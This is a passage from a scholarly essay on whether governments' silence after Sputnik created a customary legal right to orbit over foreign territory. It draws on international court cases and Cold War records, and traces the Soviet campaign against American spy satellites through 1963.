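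Becker compared space with Antarctica. The United States had claimed no territory there but maintained that its activities had given it rights on which it could later base a claim. He reserved the same position on space and denied that the United States had to claim sovereignty to protect its rights. On 20 May he told a House subcommittee that he could imagine the two launching powers agreeing to keep space peaceful and then policing it. In that case he saw "some benefit" in their stopping a third country from putting a military object in space. This differs greatly from a rule under which any state may orbit over any other.

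Sputnik helped the United States, which had been counting on small scientific satellites to establish orbital freedom. The Christian Science Monitor's *Thank Sputnik for today's orbital freedom* gives the familiar account, presenting the launch as an American strategic victory. But a customary rule also requires opinio juris, the belief that a practice is a matter of law. The United States wanted this rule more than any other country, yet it was not asserting it seven months after the launch. Its government's chief legal adviser on international questions recognised consent only to scientific satellites, and only for a limited period. If every country had made the claim he called rational, the American spy satellites then in development would have been trespassing whenever they passed over a foreign country.

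Becker may have been bargaining. He said the wide definition would give "enough elbowroom for discussion", and the United States had reason to keep a right to object to Soviet weapons in orbit. He may also have known little about the reconnaissance programme. But Eisenhower approved much the same view in a secret paper three months later, so the position cannot have been only for show.

The National Security Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space*, dated 18 August 1958, said there "may be" a general implied consent to scientific satellites during the International Geophysical Year (IGY). It warned that this consent did not necessarily extend to other types of satellite or to later years. The United States had not taken a position on what rules would apply then. Its position would depend partly on what other countries were likely to do and partly on "what activities the United States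 wishes to be free to engage in". The paper also said there was no legal basis for fixing where airspace ended. It expressed the hope that states could agree on permitted activities and leave the boundary undecided.

US officials considered reconnaissance satellites critically important, but thought some of the political consequences might be adverse and called for urgent studies of the best political framework for using them. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting* (1958), Quarles had explained on 31 July that operating such satellites would require the United States "to establish the doctrine of freedom of outer space". He may have been recalling the programme's original aim rather than describing unfinished work. Eisenhower approved eight test satellites that would orbit over the Soviet Union, but only for planning purposes, and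 the Defense Department needed his further permission before launching the first one.

### How Soviet lawyers changed their arguments

The Soviet protests of 1956 had relied on sovereignty over the air. After Sputnik, the Soviet Union needed a legal theory that let a satellite cross foreign territory without giving up the case against balloons and spy planes. G. Zadorozhny published one in the newspaper Sovetskaya Rossiya on 17 October 1957, thirteen days after the launch. According to Crane, he was the first Soviet jurist to advocate comparing outer space with the high seas, as some Western lawyers already did. His article was not a formal statement of government policy, though he later became deputy chairman of the Space Law Commission of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

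Other Soviet jurists kept the older idea that airspace had a "ceiling", which in practice depended on how high aircraft could fly. G. A. Osnitskaya, writing as A. Galina, supported this idea in July 1958. It also suited Soviet interests, since the balloons had flown below any plausible ceiling and Sputnik stayed above it.

F. N. Kovalev and I. I. Cheprov also supported the ceiling, in the 1958 Soviet Yearbook of International Law, published in 1959. But they suggested that airspace was becoming obsolete as a test of where sovereignty ended, and they clearly allowed a state to extend its sovereignty higher for security reasons. They rejected the comparison with the high seas because a state's security needs in space were different. They cited American press statements from January to March 1958, when the first American satellites flew, so American plans probably made a purely permissive rule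 look less attractive.

Many readers took Kovalev and Cheprov to mean that a state owns whatever space it can control. The Bulgarian jurist Marko Markov defended them in 1961 by pointing to a passage two paragraphs after the one usually quoted, where they had written that the ability to shoot down a spacecraft could not by itself determine the boundary. Their position was therefore closer to a reservation than to a territorial claim. A state might tolerate satellites in general and still object to one that threatened it.

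Not all Soviet jurists moved in this direction. Yevgeny Korovin, who chaired the Space Law Commission, opposed the comparison with the seas in January 1959 but changed his mind after colleagues criticised him. Osnitskaya continued to oppose it because she thought activities in space carried a greater risk. She also attacked Becker's comparison with Antarctica, saying its "obvious aim" was to help the United States claim outer space when the time came. Crane warned against stating the Soviet position categorically on any question of space law.

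His warning applies to whether the Soviet Union had ever claimed sovereignty without limit. Hand thought it had, in its case against the American balloons. Under that claim, Sputnik would have violated the sovereignty of every country it crossed, so in Hand's account the Soviets then looked for another theory that would make Sputnik lawful and espionage from space unlawful. Hand's first footnote cites Crane's article, but Crane treated this reading of the Soviet position as disputed.

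Crane traced the view that Soviet writers claimed sovereignty beyond the airspace to two American commentators writing in 1958: Leon Lipson of RAND, and Samuel Kucherov, who wrote a report for Air Force intelligence. Later authors relied on Lipson and Kucherov's reading of an article by Kislov and Krylov. Crane could find only one clear Soviet claim of this kind, which Kovalev and Cheprov made after Sputnik.

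Crane's account is more convincing, partly because the protest against the balloons did not need such a claim. If he is right, Sputnik did not force the Soviet government to abandon an established claim. Soviet lawyers had left the upper limit vague and began to define it when they had a satellite to defend. American lawyers left it vague for much the same reason: they did not yet know which Soviet satellites they might want to oppose.

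### Why did governments stay silent?

Governments seldom explain why they have not protested, so their motives must largely be inferred. In explaining the lack of protest, American officials emphasised Sputnik's scientific purpose. The Soviet Union had presented its satellites as a contribution to the IGY, and Pépin noted that their radio wavelengths had been announced around the world about three months before the launch, so anyone with a suitable receiver could listen. The balloons of 1956, by contrast, had flown under a cover story. But if governments kept quiet because they had expected a scientific satellite, their silence supports only Becker's narrow agreement and does not show that they would have accepted a camera satellite launched without notice.

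The lack of visible harm probably mattered more to most countries. Sputnik 1 was a 184-pound sphere with simple radio equipment. Unlike the balloons, it did not get in the way of aircraft. It embarrassed the United States, but that was not a legal injury. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November with a dog aboard, carried a 1,120-pound payload and showed more clearly what a Soviet rocket could deliver. But the threat came from the rocket, and protesting the satellite would not have reduced it.

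No one could have stopped a satellite in 1957. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences connects the remark about a "good turn" with the recognition that military force could not control space. The inability to stop a satellite helps explain why governments did not threaten to act, but it explains less well why they did not complain, since a government can send a diplomatic note without having a weapon to back it up. In July 1956 the Soviet Union had protested against U-2 flights that its fighters could not reach.

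Some governments, plainly including the United States, hoped to launch satellites themselves and would not have wanted a rule against them. China had announced that it intended to launch one, and Pépin reported that the Germans planned to do so within two years. This motive fits Britain less well. Hansard records the prime minister telling parliament on 14 November 1957 that the advantages of a British satellite did not then justify the expense. Most other countries had no prospect of building one, so this motive cannot account for the general silence.

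China's reaction suggests another reason for not protesting, loyalty to an ally. China had protested when American cameras crossed its territory, but it celebrated when a Soviet satellite did. There is direct evidence that the United States deliberately chose not to protest, because Quarles welcomed the absence of protests as a step towards reconnaissance from orbit. Elsewhere, the simplest explanation is that a small satellite did no damage and officials had more urgent things to discuss with Moscow. Governments in that position had not necessarily decided that the flight was lawful, and may never have considered the question.

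## When does silence count as consent in international law?

Silence counts as acceptance of a practice only if other explanations for the silence are unlikely. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the modern test in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Under Conclusion 10(3), states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

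To be in a position to react, a state must know of the practice, or the practice must be so public that the state can hardly have missed it. The state also needs enough time and ability to respond. The circumstances call for a reaction when, for example, the practice affects the state's own rights or interests, usually for the worse. The Commission added these conditions to exclude silence for reasons unrelated to the law, and it allows a state to explain its silence in another way.

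The conclusions are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in a 2018 resolution, *Identification of customary international law*, and brought them to the attention of states, so their authority depends on how well they describe the law. The rule on silence was one of the harder parts to draft. A 2015 UN report listed the significance of inaction among the issues that needed further analysis, and one delegation urged "extreme caution" because some states lack the means to respond to everything others do. The Commission drew on court decisions going back to the 1920s, which makes it fairer to judge the events of 1957 by a 2018 text.

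### Consent, estoppel and evidence

A state's silence may have three different legal effects, which people who argue about Sputnik often treat as one. It may count as consent to a particular claim by another state. It may prevent the state from changing a position that another state has relied on, which lawyers call estoppel. It may also be one piece of evidence among many that a general rule exists. Huang and Zhang draw a similar distinction in their study of how international courts treat acquiescence.

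Consent to a particular claim affects only the states involved. In the Gulf of Maine case, in which Canada and the United States disputed a boundary at sea, a chamber of the International Court of Justice (1984) defined acquiescence as "equivalent to tacit recognition manifested by unilateral conduct", which the other party may interpret as consent. Pellet (2007) quoted this definition in *Translated Oral argument by Mr Alain Pellet*, when he represented Singapore in a later case. In the Gulf of Maine dispute, Canada had issued permits to explore for oil on Georges Bank in the 1960s, and the United States had let several years pass before objecting. The chamber considered this somewhat imprudent but would not treat so brief a silence as consent.

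Pellet's case concerned Pedra Branca, a tiny island that had once belonged to Johor, now part of Malaysia. Britain and later Singapore had run a lighthouse and carried out other official acts there, and in 1953 Johor had written that it did not claim ownership. In the International Court of Justice's *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008), the majority held that "silence may also speak", but only when the other state's conduct calls for a response. Judges Simma and Abraham dissented because they thought Britain and Singapore had never clearly and publicly acted as the island's sovereign, so Johor had nothing to answer. The Court gave Pedra Branca to Singapore but, as Judge Dugard's dissent records, left the neighbouring Middle Rocks with Malaysia. Singapore's conduct had concerned the island, so Malaysia's silence about it did not affect ownership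 of the rocks.

Estoppel was one of the grounds for the decision in the Temple of Preah Vihear case. Thailand, formerly Siam, and Cambodia both claimed an ancient temple on their border. A 1904 treaty set the border along a watershed, but a map that French officers later made at Siam's request put the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam received fifty sets of the French maps in 1908, and its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for more copies. When he visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him under the French flag. A Thai survey in 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, but Thailand did not question the map with France or Cambodia until 1958.

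The International Court of Justice (1962) decided for Cambodia by nine votes to three. It held that Thailand could no longer deny having accepted the map, because it had enjoyed a stable border for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on its acceptance. The Court also found that Siam had in fact accepted the map in 1908, and cited a Latin maxim that a person who stays silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and could have. Conclusion 10(3) contains the same two conditions.

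The Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case of 1951 is the best precedent for using silence as evidence that a practice is lawful. Norway measured its territorial waters from straight lines between its outermost islands and rocks, which kept British trawlers further out. It had done so openly since 1869, and Britain made no formal protest until 1933. The Court thought the attitude of governments showed that they had not considered the method contrary to international law. Britain replied that it had not known about the Norwegian system, but the judges did not accept that a maritime power with a large interest in North Sea fishing could have been unaware of it.

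### Does custom rest on acquiescence?

Some lawyers have given silence a much larger role. Iain MacGibbon argued in the *British Year Book of International Law* in the 1950s that acquiescence is what makes custom binding. On his account, a state first acts as if it had a right. Other states whose interests suffer can protest, but if they let the practice continue, their toleration gradually turns the claim into law. This avoids an old problem with opinio juris, since the first state to do something new can hardly believe that an existing custom permits it. It also means examining how governments responded to another state's actions rather than what they believed. Bin Cheng held a related view, reported by Nie and Yang in *Revisit the Concept of International Custom in International Space Law*, that all rules of international law ultimately rest on consent, recognition, acquiescence or estoppel.

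A government may keep quiet because it agrees, because it is afraid, or because nobody in the foreign ministry has looked at the file, and its silence looks the same in each case. *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* objects that theories of tacit consent must distinguish consent from "forced acquiescence or mindless habituation". Kolb and Hêche avoid the problem by treating acquiescence as a legal fact, whose consequences do not depend on what the silent state wanted. This fits the Temple case fairly well, since it did not matter to the Court whether Siamese officials had studied the map. But it means giving up the idea that the state is bound because it agreed.

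MacGibbon's theory fits Sputnik imperfectly, because the theory starts with one state asserting a right against others. The Soviet announcement described the satellite and its orbit but did not claim a legal right to cross foreign territory. Other governments saw the conduct but had no claim to answer. Simma and Abraham thought Johor had been in roughly the same position.

### Applying the test to the first satellites

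Under the Commission's test, the evidence from Sputnik is strong that states knew about the overflights and fairly strong that they were able to react. It is weaker that the circumstances called for a reaction and that the silence lasted long enough, and weakest that states stayed silent because they believed the overflights were lawful.

**Knowledge.** The Soviet Union had announced its plans in advance, reported the launch within hours and published the orbit. Britain could not plead ignorance of a Norwegian decree, so no government could plead ignorance of a launch this public. But governments knew only about a small scientific satellite. The Commission explains that a state's confidential conduct cannot contribute to custom until other states know of it. The American reconnaissance programme was still secret, so silence about Sputnik could hardly include consent to it.

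**Ability to react.** A government could protest against a satellite without being able to stop it, just as the Soviet Union had sent notes protesting U-2 flights it could not stop. But some governments were less free to do so. Small foreign ministries had no one who could advise on orbits, and Moscow's allies had political reasons not to embarrass it. Peoples under colonial rule depended on a distant government to protest for them.

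The Commission gives particular weight to silence when another state has taken concrete action with an "immediate negative impact" on the silent state's interests. Sputnik did no damage and took nothing from anyone. A supporter of the acquiescence argument can reply that an unauthorised crossing injures sovereignty even when it does no damage, as the Soviet government had argued about the balloons. The Commission also recognises that some practices may affect virtually all states, and satellites would be a good example.

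But this reply assumes that sovereignty extended as high as Sputnik's orbit, which is the question the silence was supposed to help settle. If sovereignty stopped lower down, the satellite infringed no right, so governments had a reason to protest only if sovereignty reached that high. We cannot tell from the silence alone whether it did, because a government that thought the satellite was outside its territory would have behaved the same way as one that had never considered the matter. In the Temple case, by contrast, both sides knew that the border had to run somewhere and that the map showed where.

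Britain had been silent for more than sixty years and Thailand for fifty, but barely fifteen months passed between the launch of Sputnik and the end of 1958. That is much shorter than the American silence that the Gulf of Maine chamber considered too brief. The short period does not necessarily rule out consent, because the International Law Commission sets no minimum and notes that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in space law, although it rejects "instant" custom. The crossings were also very frequent, since Sputnik 1 orbited the Earth about 1,400 times before it burned up in January 1958. But this repetition probably adds little, because a government that saw no reason to respond to the first crossing would hardly have reconsidered at the thousandth, and only two states had launched anything.

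Most other states stayed silent. The Commission accepts that a practice by relatively few states may be enough if others' inaction shows that they accept it as law. But it requires separate evidence for practice and for belief, and it counts inaction as practice only when a state deliberately refrains from acting. Anyone who relied on the silence of 1957 would therefore need to show that governments chose to stay silent and that they did so because they thought the flight was lawful.

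The evidence is thinnest on whether states believed that orbiting over other countries was lawful. For silence to count, the states that could have reacted must have understood the practice to be in accordance with customary law. According to the Commission, convenience or political expediency is not enough, and most of the likely motives for silence in 1957 were of that kind. The American silence was deliberate, but Quarles's pleasure at the absence of protests suggests that he did not think the rule was already secure.

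Becker's testimony further weakens the American silence as evidence. The Commission warns in its commentary that statements made at the time denying a rule may cancel the effect of practice that seems to support it. Becker publicly limited any implied consent to scientific satellites during the IGY, though he didn't deny that such a rule could develop.

Almost forty years after Sputnik, some governments still distinguished between tolerating a practice and accepting it as law. Nie and Yang describe a 1996 questionnaire that asked the 61 members of COPUOS, the United Nations committee on outer space, about aerospace objects passing through airspace after re-entry. Fourteen gave substantive answers. The Czech Republic, Germany, Pakistan, South Korea and Syria answered that precedents did not mean a customary rule had formed, while Russia and several other states took a different view. The question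 concerned passage at much lower heights than an orbit, so the answers are not evidence about orbital overflight itself.

The launching states did well not to ask anyone for permission. The Commission discusses the Right of Passage case of 1960, which concerned the movement of Portuguese troops and armed police across Indian territory between Portugal's possessions. These forces had needed authorisation each time, and the Court held that Portugal therefore had no right of passage for them, even if the authorities had always agreed. The American directive of 1955 had avoided this problem by ruling out any step that implied a need for consent.

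If a court had considered at the end of 1958 whether states had accepted satellites, it would probably have found that they tolerated small scientific ones. It would have had much more trouble finding that they recognised a permanent right to orbit any satellite for any purpose.

### Was any consent needed?

All of this assumes that the Soviet Union needed other states' acceptance. Another view, which relies on the Lotus case of 1927, is that it did not, because no rule prohibited putting a satellite into orbit. In that case, Turkey prosecuted a French officer after a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule permitting the trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot be presumed", so France had to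 identify a rule prohibiting the trial, which it failed to do.

More recent authorities leave room for this approach. The Commission says in a footnote that it does not mean to suggest that a state must point to a right where there is no prohibition. The Gulf of Maine chamber of the International Court of Justice described customary law as including only a "limited set of norms" for coexistence and cooperation, and thought it unrewarding to look for ready-made rules in a new and unsettled field. The case concerned the sea, but spaceflight in 1957 was newer and even less settled.

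The argument's weakness is that states already had a rule against unauthorised flight over foreign territory, but had not decided how high it applied. The Lotus judgment does not resolve this, because the judges also held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule that allows it. The presumption therefore favours the launching state if the satellite is outside national territory, and probably the state below if it is inside. Which presumption applies depends on where national territory ends, and this was unknown in 1957.

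The judges in Lotus noted that governments had not protested when foreign courts prosecuted their nationals over collisions at sea. They reasoned that those governments probably would have protested if they had thought the trials violated international law. By the same reasoning, the lack of protest in 1957 suggests that few governments thought airspace sovereignty plainly covered a satellite. This inference seems safer than inferring consent, because it does not require governments to have agreed to anything. The physical difference between an aircraft and an object in orbit supports it, as do the opinions of the many lawyers who had placed the limit of airspace well below 228 km.

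The mere absence of a prohibition gives a launching state less security than a customary right. Other states could still adopt a prohibition later, and they would give up no existing right by doing so. If custom has established a right of passage, a state below cannot end it by objecting later. American planners wanted the security of an established right because they intended to use satellites for decades.

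### How a state keeps its right to object

The most direct option is a protest, which has to be clear and reasonably prompt. Britain's note of 1933 was clear, but it came after Norway had applied its method for more than sixty years. A single protest may not be enough indefinitely. The Commission expects states that want an exemption from an emerging rule to repeat their objection when further silence might suggest that they have given it up, but they need not object on every occasion if their position is already well known.

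A reservation is milder than a protest. The state lets the conduct continue but records that it does not accept some legal consequence. In the Temple case, the International Court of Justice observed that Thailand could have kept using the French map while reserving its position on the map's accuracy. A government in October 1957 could similarly have congratulated Soviet scientists and added that it conceded nothing about other satellites or how high its sovereignty extended. Such a note would have taken little effort and made later arguments from silence much harder.

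Becker's testimony came close to this. He was speaking to American senators rather than foreign governments, but the testimony was public, and the Commission counts official statements before a legislature as a form of state practice. The policy paper that Eisenhower approved in August 1958 contained a similar reservation. It recorded what the administration thought, but it was secret, so it did nothing to preserve the American position against other states.

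If a customary rule seems likely to form, a state can try to exempt itself as a persistent objector. It must state its objection clearly to other states while the rule is still forming, and maintain it before and after the rule is established. The rule then does not apply to that state for as long as it keeps objecting. The International Law Commission distinguishes this from opposition by a significant number of states, which can prevent a general rule from forming.

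Lawyers disagree about how well the courts have supported the persistent objector rule. Its defenders often cite the Fisheries case, because Norway had opposed a ten-mile limit on the lines a state may draw across its bays. But *The Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law* notes that Ian Brownlie, a leading British authority, thought Norway had objected after the ten-mile limit was already a rule, and that other states had then acquiesced in its departure from it. Persistent objector status is also hard to keep. The Commission gives the example of states that opposed a twelve-mile territorial sea but dropped their objections as part of a wider settlement on the law of the sea.

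A state that misses the formative period has no equivalent protection. Bederman (2011), in *Acquiescence, Objection and the Death of Customary International Law*, discusses the "Mandatory View", the American scholars Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati's term for the view that no state can withdraw unilaterally from a customary rule once it exists. *The Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law* includes a formulation under which the rule also binds states that enter the international system after it has formed. This is harsh on countries that became independent after 1957, since they could not have objected to the first satellites and may have found the rule already in place at independence.

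No government is known to have begun a persistent objection to orbital overflight in 1957 or 1958. The Soviet Union had perhaps the strongest reason to enter at least a reservation, since it had already caught the United States flying camera balloons over its territory. But it would have had to explain why other countries should accept Soviet satellites overhead while it kept the right to refuse theirs.

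## Why did Soviet objections to spy satellites fail?

From 1960 the Soviet Union objected to satellites photographing its territory, but not to satellites passing overhead. Soviet lawyers called the photography espionage, and in 1962 their government asked the United Nations to condemn it. Late in 1963 Soviet diplomats stopped raising the subject and gave no public reason. By then the Soviet Union was flying its own camera satellites, it could not bring down the American ones, and only its allies supported a ban.

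### From the U-2 to Corona

The Soviet case against spy planes had been much easier to make. The U-2, a high-altitude aircraft operated by the CIA, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. Moscow protested within days, but the flights continued, totalling about two dozen in four years. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. According to *Some Legal Implications of the U2 and RB47 Incidents*, Soviet statements put the plane's height at 60,000 to 68,000 feet (18 to 21 km), and a military court convicted the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, of espionage. The Soviet government could support its case with the wreckage, the pilot and a settled rule about airspace. Eisenhower admitted that he had authorised the flights over the Soviet Union, and he ended them.

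The satellites American officials had been planning since the 1950s took over from the U-2 almost at once. The public knew Corona, a joint CIA and Air Force programme, as Discoverer, a series of engineering and scientific flights. The satellite dropped its exposed film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule by its parachute over the Pacific. The first successful catch came on 19 August 1960, the day the Moscow court sentenced Powers. That capsule held pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together had covered.

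Soraghan, in *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a legal study from 1967, explains what such cameras could see. The finest detail on the ground, G, depends on the camera's height h, the focal length of its lens F, and the number of lines R that the film can separate in each millimetre:

G = h / (F × R)

Film of the time could usually separate about 40 lines per millimetre. A mapping satellite whose height was 800,000 times its focal length could therefore resolve details about 20 metres across on the ground (800,000 / 40 = 20,000 mm). A lower satellite with a longer lens and a ratio of 100,000 could resolve 2.5 metres. A 1960 report on preventing surprise attack estimated that a resolution of 75 to 100 feet (23 to 30 metres) was enough to find missile launch pads, and that 5 to 10 feet (1.5 to 3 metres) would identify the weapons. Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist at RAND, put the U-2's resolution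 at five to seven feet (1.5 to 2.1 metres). The lower satellite's pictures would thus be slightly less detailed than the aircraft's, but satellites could cover far more ground. From 150 miles up, a camera with a wide enough view could in principle cover six million square miles a day, and the whole Soviet Union was less than nine million.

### The Soviet case

Soviet lawyers now needed an argument against satellite photography that did not challenge the right to orbit. Gennady Zhukov, executive secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Space Law Commission, published one in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* in October 1960. According to Crane, Zhukov thought an analogy could be drawn with air law, which treats aerial espionage as unlawful and restricts photography. The analogy was risky for a country with satellites, because air law also lets a state exclude the aircraft themselves.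 A year earlier, Zhukov had said that a relatively low upper limit to sovereignty was quite possible, provided security was ensured.

His article also quoted Khrushchev's argument that a country that only wants to defend itself has no need to know where its opponent's missile bases are. Khrushchev said the information is useful to a state that intends to strike first and must destroy the missiles to avoid retaliation. The argument had some force, since American planners did use reconnaissance to choose targets. Soraghan replied that an attacker would probably keep some missiles in reserve, and the victim would need to know where they were. He added that satellites can count weapons as well as locate them, so a government that can see how few its opponent has may build fewer itself. In 1960 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles, and its wish to hide this was probably a stronger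 reason to object than anything in the legal articles.

Soviet spokesmen made two legal arguments against spy satellites. One was that space should be used only for peaceful purposes, and that reconnaissance was not peaceful because it was military. The other was that spying is illegal wherever the spy is. A Soviet delegate told a General Assembly committee that the target of surveillance was "a secret guarded by a sovereign state", and that collecting it intruded on that state's rights whatever the method. On this theory, the violation lay in taking the information, so it did not matter where airspace ended.

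Soraghan thought the second argument extended an existing idea more than it introduced a new one, since courts had sometimes let states act against conduct abroad that had effects at home. He also saw that it suited Moscow better than the claim, made by some Soviet writers, that sovereignty reached as high as security required, which other governments could have used against Soviet satellites. A rule protecting secrets would mostly benefit a closed society, so Western governments were unlikely to accept it. In addition, although almost every country punishes spies under its own law, governments had not treated peacetime spying as a wrong for which one state owes another redress. Even the Hague rules of 1907, which deal with wartime, define a spy as someone who gathers information secretly inside a belligerent's zone of operations.

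### A campaign without a protest

The Soviet press began condemning types of American satellite soon after the U-2 affair. On 23 July 1961 the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* named particular satellites for the first time. It put Midas III and Tiros III in the same legal category as the U-2 and called them "acts of aggression". Midas was designed to detect missile launches by their heat, but Tiros was a weather satellite. On 8 June 1962, Soviet and American scientists agreed in Geneva that their countries should exchange cloud pictures from weather satellites.

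The Soviet government itself was more careful. Crane observed in 1962 that it had never officially protested any American space activity. The closest thing was a semi-official protest by Zhukov's commission against Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of fine copper needles into orbit for radio communication. Moscow had sent notes about the balloons and the U-2, so the lack of one about satellites looks deliberate. Such a note would have invited questions about what Soviet satellites were doing over America.

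Soviet officials also tried quieter approaches. During talks on scientific cooperation in 1962, the academician Anatoly Blagonravov briefly mentioned spy satellites to Hugh Dryden of NASA. According to *The Partnership*, a NASA history, Dryden answered politely that political and legal questions were outside his authority.

The Soviet Union made its formal demand on 10 September 1962, in a draft declaration of principles submitted to the UN committee COPUOS (reprinted in Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space*). Under Principle 2, all states were free to explore and use space. Under Principle 8, using satellites to collect intelligence in foreign territory was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". In the draft, the Soviet Union therefore accepted freedom of orbital overflight but objected to its use for collecting intelligence.

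The wording of principle 8 was oddly mild. The same draft said that war propaganda in space "shall be prohibited", but did not say this of reconnaissance. A second Soviet draft, on rescuing astronauts and returning spacecraft, had a more practical provision. A country that found a foreign satellite on its territory or at sea would normally return it, but not if it carried equipment for collecting intelligence. The Soviet Union could apply this rule to anything that fell within its reach, but it would not affect satellites still in orbit.

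Few governments supported the Soviet objections. Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania did, while Britain, Canada, Australia and Belgium sided with the United States. Neutral countries generally took no position. Soraghan suggested that they were not very concerned, which seems right, since the satellites mainly photographed the Soviet Union, the United States and their allies.

### The American reply

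The United States had to defend its spy satellites without admitting that it had them. On 26 May 1962, President Kennedy ordered a review in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962) because negotiations on disarmament and space had raised the problem of "what constitutes legitimate use of outer space", particularly for satellite reconnaissance. He asked for a position that would not restrict the United States or compromise secret programmes, but would still let it work for disarmament and cooperation in space.

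The resulting policy of July 1962 had eighteen points. According to the NRO, the policy's aims included keeping the freedom to operate reconnaissance satellites unilaterally, stopping foreign governments from interfering politically or physically, and preventing disclosure of the details. American officials told the heads of government of the NATO countries about the programme that summer. In February 1963 the officials who reviewed the policy advised against wider disclosure. By then the Defense Department had stopped using the satellites' public names. The secret was not very well kept, since a book on space law had reported in 1961 that Discoverer was doing reconnaissance.

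Senator Albert Gore gave the basic American answer at the United Nations on 3 December 1962, comparing observation from space with observation from the high seas. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, developed it in a speech at McGill University in Montreal in April 1963. The exact day is uncertain. Hand's paper seems to have given 13 April, which a government reviewer wanted changed to 17 April, but the later date is unlikely because Christol cites a press release of the speech dated 12 April.

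Meeker began with a resolution that the General Assembly had passed unanimously in December 1961, with the Soviet Union voting for it. It declared space free for exploration and use by all states "in conformity with international law". He concluded that observation "comes within the freedom which the General Assembly has recognized". He also argued that international law does not restrict observation from places outside national jurisdiction. A foreign coast may be watched by a ship on the high seas or an aircraft above them.

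Much of the speech was about forest fires, snow cover, icebergs and insect damage, all of which satellites might one day monitor. The examples supported Meeker's main practical point, that no workable line divides military from civilian observation. A sensor that detects the heat of a forest fire might also detect a missile launch, and armed forces use weather pictures too. He said that any space activity should be judged by whether it is consistent with the UN Charter and other legal obligations. He called military observation a "potential use", although Corona had been returning film for more than two and a half years.

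The appeal to the 1961 resolution was weaker than it looked. The resolution did not mention observation, and its phrase about international law did not settle whether a particular use was lawful. The Soviet Union voted for the resolution while Soviet newspapers were condemning American spy satellites, so the vote can hardly have meant that the Soviet Union accepted them. Meeker's argument also went well beyond the narrow consent that Becker had described to the Senate in 1958.

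The comparison with the high seas was stronger. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 24 April that the seas were not completely free either, because states with maritime interests set up warning zones and restricted areas there. He added that the observer's altitude did not matter. But none of the restrictions he listed was a general ban on observation, and Soraghan pointed out that states, including the Soviet Union, commonly watched foreign coasts from ships.

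American officials were also willing to accept the rule they proposed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, published in October 1963, reported that Quarles had once said the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites. Quarles died in 1959, so he said this before either country had a working one.

### Why did the Soviet Union drop the demand?

The Soviet position changed within a few months. On 16 April 1963 the Soviet Union submitted a revised draft that kept the clause on intelligence-gathering. On 3 May its delegate told the legal subcommittee of COPUOS that espionage was inadmissible "in any environment". The jurist Korovin repeated in September that spying from space was illegal, but Soraghan found no later Soviet statement saying so. Soviet delegates did not raise the matter when COPUOS met in September and November, and the declaration that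 the General Assembly adopted in December does not mention it.

Soraghan called the reasons "unknown", but thought the Soviet Union might have come to value reconnaissance from space enough to give up its objections. Later historians have mostly preferred this explanation. The Soviet camera satellites, called Zenit, flew under the name Kosmos, which the Soviet Union gave to satellites of many kinds. Soraghan collected Western estimates of three reconnaissance flights in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964. Shortly before he lost power in October 1964, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet satellites were constantly photographing American military installations.

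Having its own spy satellites did not by itself end the Soviet Union's campaign against them. Zenit first flew successfully in April 1962, more than four months before the Soviet Union proposed its clause, so for over a year Soviet diplomats condemned a practice that their own armed forces had taken up. Perhaps the diplomats were slow to adjust, or the government expected to lose the argument and saw little risk in making it. As the flights became routine, the Soviet Union would have lost more from a ban. It still had less to gain from satellites than the United States did, because much of what it wanted to know about American forces was available in newspapers and congressional hearings.

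The Soviet Union also could not have enforced a ban on spy satellites. A Soviet missile had ended the U-2 flights, but the country did not test a weapon against a target satellite until 1968. It could not easily have checked compliance either, because a camera satellite can pass for a weather or research satellite unless somebody inspects it before launch. The Soviet government was resisting inspection of its own territory and was unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors at its launch sites.

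American secrecy probably made it easier for Soviet leaders to drop their objections. In the U-2 affair of 1960, Khrushchev had a captured pilot and an American president who took responsibility, and both sides were publicly humiliated. With satellites, he had nothing to display and no official admission to answer. This is an inference from how the two governments behaved. The American papers from 1962 and 1963 show that officials wanted to avoid interference and embarrassment, but they don't show how Soviet leaders saw the matter.

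Bargaining over the UN declaration helps explain the timing. In the summer of 1963, in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, Cleveland and Meeker advised Secretary of State Dean Rusk to approach the Soviets again. They believed that the nuclear test ban talks and the Soviet quarrel with China had improved the chances of agreement, and reported that Fedorenko was "eager for consultations". Hand, who served on the American delegation, lists four Soviet demands that had blocked progress that spring. The final declaration partly met three of them, on war propaganda, private activity in space and a veto over potentially harmful experiments, but gave the Soviet Union nothing on reconnaissance.

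Neither Hand nor the memorandum records a trade, although that is what this looks like, and the memorandum does not mention spy satellites at all. Soraghan also considered that the Soviets may have wanted to keep their own military options open, which would have made their demand about reconnaissance increasingly awkward. In the spring of 1963 Soviet delegates had stopped asking for all military uses of space to be declared illegal and had begun to say that only general disarmament could settle the question. The negotiations explain why the demand disappeared that autumn, and the Soviet satellites and the lack of any means of enforcement seem to best explain why it never returned.

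### What did dropping it concede?

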